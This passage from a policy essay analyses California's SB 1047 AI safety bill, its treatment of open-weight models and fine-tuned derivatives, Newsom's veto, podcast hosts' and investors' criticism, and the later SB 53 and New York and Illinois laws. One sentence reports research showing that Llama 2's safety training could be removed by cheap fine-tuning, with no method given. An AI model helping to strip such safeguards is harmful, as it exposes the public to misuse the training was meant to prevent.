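The opponents also included most of the companies that, according to the regulatory capture argument, should have benefited. The bill would have covered Google, Meta and OpenAI, and none of them seems to have thought that its burden on smaller rivals made it worth having. Start-ups' remaining reason to worry was the supply of open-weight models.

### Would companies have stopped releasing open-weight models?

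Y Combinator wrote that the shutdown duty, which it called a "kill switch", could amount to a ban on open-source AI. A developer can't switch off a copy that a stranger has downloaded, so a duty to do so would have made open releases illegal. The Senate text could be read as imposing that duty. The June text then excluded models that people had received under a standard open licence, and the Final text limited the duty to models and copies "controlled by a developer". By August the objection was out of date, although Li and others kept making it.

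The bill still contained a narrower shutdown power, which required cloud companies to be able to cut off a customer using enough computing power to train a covered model. The cutoff would include any open-weight models the customer was running there.

Responsibility for other people's modifications was a harder problem. Midha compared it to holding a carmaker liable for every accident in a car that the driver had altered. Under the Senate text the original developer had to guard against dangerous uses of any derivative. The Final text divided responsibility by the size of the modification:

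- If someone fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million, the result was a new covered model and the person who made it took on the developer's duties.
- If the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million but took fewer operations, the result was a derivative and the original developer had to take reasonable care that it did not cause a critical harm.
- Fine-tuning for $10 million or less fell outside the definition of a derivative altogether, if one reads the text literally.

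The last rule looks like a drafting mistake, because cheap fine-tuning is the easiest way to make a model dangerous. Simon Lermen and colleagues showed in 2023 that they could remove the safety training from Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* does not mention the gap and treats any modified version as a derivative. In practice the gap might not have protected developers much, because they would have had to consider modifications of any size in their protocols, and a court could still have found that the original model had "materially enabled" the harm.

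So Midha's comparison was too strong, since the bill required reasonable care and did not make developers liable for every misuse. It also excluded harms that depended on information an ordinary person could find elsewhere, and harms to which the model had not materially contributed. Wiener argued that developers of any size could already be sued for negligence, so the bill added little. a16z replied that contracts between developers and users often rule out claims for purely financial losses. But victims of a cyberattack on a power grid usually have no contract with the developer, and their losses may include deaths and injuries. a16z had a stronger point when it said that the bill added new paperwork and let a public prosecutor seek fines.

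Dean Ball, a policy researcher at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, still expected fewer open releases because of the incentives companies would face. A company that publishes its model's weights cannot watch for misuse, block users or repair a weakness after launch, as it could if it kept the model on its own servers. It therefore has to judge in advance what strangers will be able to do with the model over many years, knowing that a jury may review that judgement after a disaster. A cautious legal department might advise against publishing even if the company would probably win in court. The House Science Committee Democrats argued in a published letter to the Assembly's speaker that openness helps competition by giving small firms access to markets.

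Lessig, by contrast, thought safety rules would make open models more trustworthy and therefore more popular. That may be true of the businesses that use these models, but it does little to reassure a company deciding whether to publish one.

Ball's prediction is plausible for the largest models, and the bill was intended to prevent the release of any model that anyone could cheaply turn into a weapon. But companies would probably also have held back some safe models because they couldn't be sure the models were safe. In 2024 this mainly concerned Meta, whose largest Llama model was below half the threshold, so the bill would not have covered any of the Llama models that start-ups were then using.

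## The veto, and what the hosts and lawmakers did next

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, a day before his deadline. The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but it did not try. The final text had received 30 votes in the Senate, enough for an override, and 48 in the Assembly, six too few.

### Newsom's reasons

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the largest ones, or more so, and that a law aimed only at the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also thought the bill should have considered whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. Instead, he wrote, it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large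 system performed them.

The point about small models has some merit. Models trained on DNA or protein sequences need far less computing power than general chatbots. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 therefore set the reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological data at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold. SB 1047 had no separate threshold for these models.

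The complaint about basic functions is weaker, because a model that answers customers' questions about lost parcels may also be able to help someone make a pathogen. The danger depends on what the model can do for its worst user. Rules about uses suit hiring or lending, where a known company uses a system for a known purpose, but they do less to stop a terrorist, who is already breaking the law.

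Newsom also wanted rules that were based on evidence and could keep pace with the technology. Friedberg had made a similar point to Altman in May, when he said the details of such bills would make no sense within 12 months. Newsom did not mention that the final text would have let a state agency revise the compute threshold starting in 2027.

The two men's arguments support different conclusions, though. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, that is a reason to regulate more companies, including the start-ups the All-In hosts invest in. Newsom did not mention start-ups, open-source models, liability or regulatory capture in his message. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted". He added that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, whereas Altman had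 told the hosts he feared separate rules in each state.

Senator Scott Wiener thought Newsom was contradicting himself. In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he summed up the criticism as "that the bill doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". He said he would have welcomed Newsom's suggestions while there was still time to change the text. That complaint is fair, since Wiener had accepted many of Anthropic's requests in August and could have added a threshold for biological models at the same time.

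Wiener also called it "patently absurd" to imply that the bill had no empirical basis, because leading AI researchers had helped write it. This is less convincing, because their support showed that experts took the risk seriously, but in 2024 there was little direct evidence that a model could help cause a catastrophe. His better argument, which he had often made before, was that nobody could enforce the companies' voluntary promises.

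### Did the podcast influence the veto?

There is little sign that the podcast influenced Newsom's veto. He had already warned against over-regulating AI on 29 May, at a generative AI summit that the state held with Stanford and UC Berkeley. *Gavin Newsom warns against perils of over-regulating AI* (White, 2024) reported him saying that "if we over-regulate, if we overindulge, if we chase the shiny object", California could end up in "a perilous position". The All-In episode that criticised the bill's threshold came out nine days after the summit. The Altman interview was earlier, but nobody in it named SB 1047.

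Newsom's ties to the tech industry were also much older than the podcast. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) traces them to his time as a San Francisco supervisor and mayor. Google's founders came to his wedding, and Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, is godfather to his oldest child. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors each gave over $100,000 to his campaign against the 2021 recall attempt. Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 lobbying the state on SB 1047 and dozens of other policies in the first half of 2024.

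Three journalistic accounts of the campaign against the bill name other people and don't mention All-In. *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024) mentions the investors Marc Andreessen, Garry Tan and Ron Conway, along with Lofgren and Pelosi. Conway had supported both Newsom and Wiener. The article also gives reasons why Newsom might have vetoed the bill without any campaign: California depends heavily on income tax from the technology industry, and a governor who may run for president has reason not to anger the industry's donors. Transformer's hostile commentary, *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, adds that a16z had hired a lobbyist close to Newsom. *Things I learned making the SB 1047 documentary* traces the opponents' talking points from a16z to Li, members of Congress and finally Pelosi.

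The hosts were also poorly placed to persuade Newsom. Sacks and Palihapitiya had supported the campaign to recall him, and in June 2024 they held a fundraiser for Donald Trump in San Francisco. The podcast could have had an indirect effect by making founders more hostile to the bill, and some of those founders pressured Wiener. But a16z and Y Combinator had their own podcasts, letters and events for that purpose, so any contribution from All-In would be hard to isolate.

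Days before the veto, Newsom told the Los Angeles Times that with a bill like this "it depends on who the last person on the call was". He may have had unreported private conversations about the bill, but the remark isn't evidence that he had one with the hosts.

### What the hosts said after the veto

Calacanis discussed the veto with Alex Wilhelm, his co-host on his other podcast, This Week in Startups. According to the show notes, they spent about 15 minutes on SB 1047 and the reactions to it in *The AI Supercycle, California's AI Safety Bill Vetoed*, released on 1 October 2024.

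Recall's machine-written summary, *The AI Supercycle, California's AI Safety Bill Vetoed* (2024), gives the main argument as a call for lawmakers to regulate harmful uses of AI, not the models themselves. It also includes praise for Meta's release of Llama and a worry that start-ups relying on a company like OpenAI could suffer as the games company Zynga did when it depended on Facebook. The summary does not separate Calacanis's remarks from Wilhelm's. It describes the bill as requiring companies to disclose code and data sources, which the final text did not do, but the software may have introduced that error.

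The argument about uses was close to Newsom's and to the one Midha made in June. The worry about dependence is a reason to want open-weight models, so start-ups had a real interest in how the bill treated Meta. Economic Security California Action had co-sponsored the bill because of a similar worry.

All-In seems to have paid the veto little attention. Its notes for 11 October (All-In, 2024) list segments on hurricanes, the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, a possible break-up of Google and the presidential election, but none on the bill. The bill came up again shortly before Christmas, in the episode *DOGE kills its first bill, Zuck vs OpenAI, Google's AI comeback*, with Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the cloud storage company Box, as the guest. Sacks was away in Washington because Trump had just chosen him as an adviser on AI.

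Friedberg asked Levie how he had reacted to the Biden administration's proposals on AI, and mentioned that California's bill had specified "the number of parameters in a model". In fact the bill counted training compute, and its text had been final for almost four months by then. The argument about outdated thresholds applies to compute too, so the mistake affects that argument less than it affects Friedberg's description of what officials wanted to control.

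Levie said he had opposed SB 1047 because he did not want each state to have its own approach and thought the bill's authors saw progress in AI as inherently risky. He said the bill "just ratcheted up" the consequences for developers from the first proposal to the last. In most respects the bill became more lenient, especially through the August amendments, which Bustamante (2024) describes in *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill* as a response to industry advice. Levie's description does fit two changes, an earlier start for outside audits and the loss of the exemption for models that developers could show to be safe.

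He then asked whether Mark Zuckerberg would still want to release the next Llama. He said companies should not need "a whole council before every model gets released" for fear that the government would sue them for hundreds of millions of dollars "if one person does something wrong with the model".

In context, Levie probably meant meetings inside a company whose lawyers were worried about lawsuits, which is a reasonable prediction and similar to Dean Ball's argument about open-weight models. If he meant the state's Board of Frontier Models, he was mistaken, because the board had no say over individual releases. The governor and legislature would have appointed the board's members, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

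The bill capped fines for a first violation at 10 per cent of a model's computing cost, so a $200 million fine would have required a model that cost $2 billion to train, twenty times the bill's minimum. Damages had no cap, however, so one person's misuse of a model, such as an attack on a power grid, could have led to a case of the size Levie feared. The Attorney General would still have had to show that the developer had broken the law, for example by failing to take reasonable care. Levie left out that condition, which was the bill's main protection for a careful company.

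### Sacks in government

Trump announced on 5 December 2024 that Sacks would be the White House's "AI and crypto czar". Sacks took the job as a special government employee, a part-time status that let him stay at Craft Ventures. He continued to appear on All-In, where the hosts discussed the national policy he was helping to make.

On 30 May 2025 the show ran a segment called "The AI Doomer Ecosystem". Sacks described a network of donors, advocacy groups and former Biden officials with links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has paid for much of the research on AI risk. He suspected that the network's members wanted global control over computing power, and he treated this as another case of regulatory capture.

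Some of the connections are real. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, had given millions of dollars to the Center for AI Safety, whose advocacy arm co-sponsored SB 1047, and several Biden officials had moved to Anthropic. But the bill's supporters also included Hollywood actors and Elon Musk, who had no obvious place in such a network. A campaign's funding is a good reason to read its claims carefully, but it doesn't settle whether developers should have to test their models.

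Eight days before that episode, the House of Representatives had passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Many Republicans wanted to keep state laws on child safety and on the imitation of artists' voices, and some objected to overriding state laws when Congress had no rules to replace them.

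### Which parts of SB 1047 became law

On the day of the veto, Newsom also announced a group of experts to advise on AI rules. He named Fei-Fei Li, the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at UC Berkeley (California Governor's Office, 2024). Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action called it "ironic" that Newsom had chosen Li, an outspoken opponent of the bill. Li answered that if having a start-up was a conflict of interest, so was working for a large technology company.

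The California Governor's Office (2025) presented the group's report on 17 June 2025. The report was more useful to Wiener than Olle had feared. It recommended that developers be open about their safety practices, that the state collect reports of incidents, and that the law protect whistleblowers. It described training compute as an imperfect measure that could still serve as a first filter.

Wiener built SB 53 around these ideas, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. *Newsom suggests he will sign major California AI bill* (2025) reports that the largest laboratories did not publicly oppose the bill this time and that Anthropic supported it. Newsom had objected to regulating by size when he vetoed SB 1047, but SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. It adds a revenue condition, which does not address his objection, since a small company with a dangerous specialised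 model still has no duties under the law.

SB 53 required less of the companies above the threshold than SB 1047 would have. Under SB 1047, a court could have decided that a developer's precautions were not good enough. Under SB 53, a large developer must write and publish its own safety framework, and it can comply by following that framework even if it is weak. The state can fine the developer for breaking its own promises or making false statements about risk.

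New York and Illinois have since passed related laws. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that the law applies to large developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The Illinois law, SB 315, is the first in any state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

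| Provision in SB 1047's final text | What became of it by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Published safety protocol | California, New York and Illinois require one from the largest developers |
| Report of a safety incident within 72 hours | New York has the same deadline; California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Protection for whistleblowers | In SB 53 |
| CalCompute | In SB 53, as a plan that still needs funding |
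| Yearly independent audit from 2026 | In the Illinois law, from 2028 |
| Duty of reasonable care, and a ban on releases with an unreasonable risk | Not in SB 53; New York legislators passed a similar ban but gave it up in negotiations with Hochul |
| Ability to shut a model down | Not in SB 53 |
| Identity checks on large cloud customers | Not in SB 53 |
| First fine of up to 10 per cent of computing cost | Up to $1 million in California and New York |

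The maximum fine for a first violation by a laboratory with a $150 million model has fallen from $15 million to $1 million. Lawmakers did not bring back the shutdown duty or the responsibility for other people's misuse, the provisions that opponents had linked most closely to open-weight models.

California legislators also introduced bills on auditing in the 2025–26 session. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors, with rules on their independence. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 proposed state-approved private bodies that could certify a developer's precautions. Both bills concerned who may check a company's work, but neither would have restored SB 1047's requirement that every large developer hire an auditor.

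Nobody appears to have measured whether SB 53 has harmed start-ups or reduced open releases. The law took effect only in January 2026, and its main duties do not apply to companies with less than $500 million in revenue, so any direct effect on ordinary start-ups should be very small. An effect on open-weight models would be hard to isolate. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025, two months before Newsom signed the law, that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. If Meta publishes fewer weights, competition and its own safety concerns are at least as likely as the law to be the cause. The predictions that All-In's hosts and guests made about SB 1047 remain untested because the law that passed lacks the provisions they feared most.

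### The argument over state laws since SB 53

The hosts' criticism broadened from one bill to state regulation in general. An episode from the days after Newsom signed SB 53 has "State AI Regulation Frenzy" in its title (transcribed in Speak's *Biggest LBO Ever, SPAC 2.0, Open Source AI Models*). On 14 October 2025 Sacks used almost the same words on X, where he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and held it mainly responsible for a wave of state rules that he said was hurting start-ups.

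This is hard to defend as a description of SB 53, because the law puts its heaviest duties on Anthropic and a few competitors of similar size. Sacks had a better case against the laws of other states. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, for example, applied to businesses that used AI for decisions about jobs, loans or housing, many of them far smaller than Anthropic. Complying with several such laws could be expensive for a young company.

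In November the hosts discussed the need for a federal framework, according to the topic list published with the episode's transcript on Cockatoo. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to propose a national law that would override conflicting state rules. The order could not repeal SB 53 by itself, since only Congress or the courts can set aside a state law.

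Sacks's position had changed somewhat. In June 2024 he had called federal action premature, but by the end of 2025 he was working on a federal law. The two views are compatible if the law is mainly meant to prevent stricter state rules. In March 2026 he stepped down as AI czar but remained co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology.

Congress had still not overridden the state laws by November 2026, when New York was already registering developers. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported that Anthropic had circulated its own draft federal bill in Congress, which would override some state laws. Safety advocates thought the draft was too weak, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the clause on state laws because its wording was imprecise. The draft is hard to reconcile with Sacks's claim that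 the company was driving state regulation, though a critic could answer that a large company may try to shape federal rules as well.

In This Week in Startups' *Anthropic wants to slow AI down and Bernie wants 50%* (2026), released on 6 June, Calacanis and his co-host Lon Harris discussed Anthropic's call to slow down AI development. A summary of the episode lists the argument that companies lose credibility when they ask for regulation while continuing to build, and that regulatory capture may be the result. Much the same argument about Altman had come up on All-In in May 2023.
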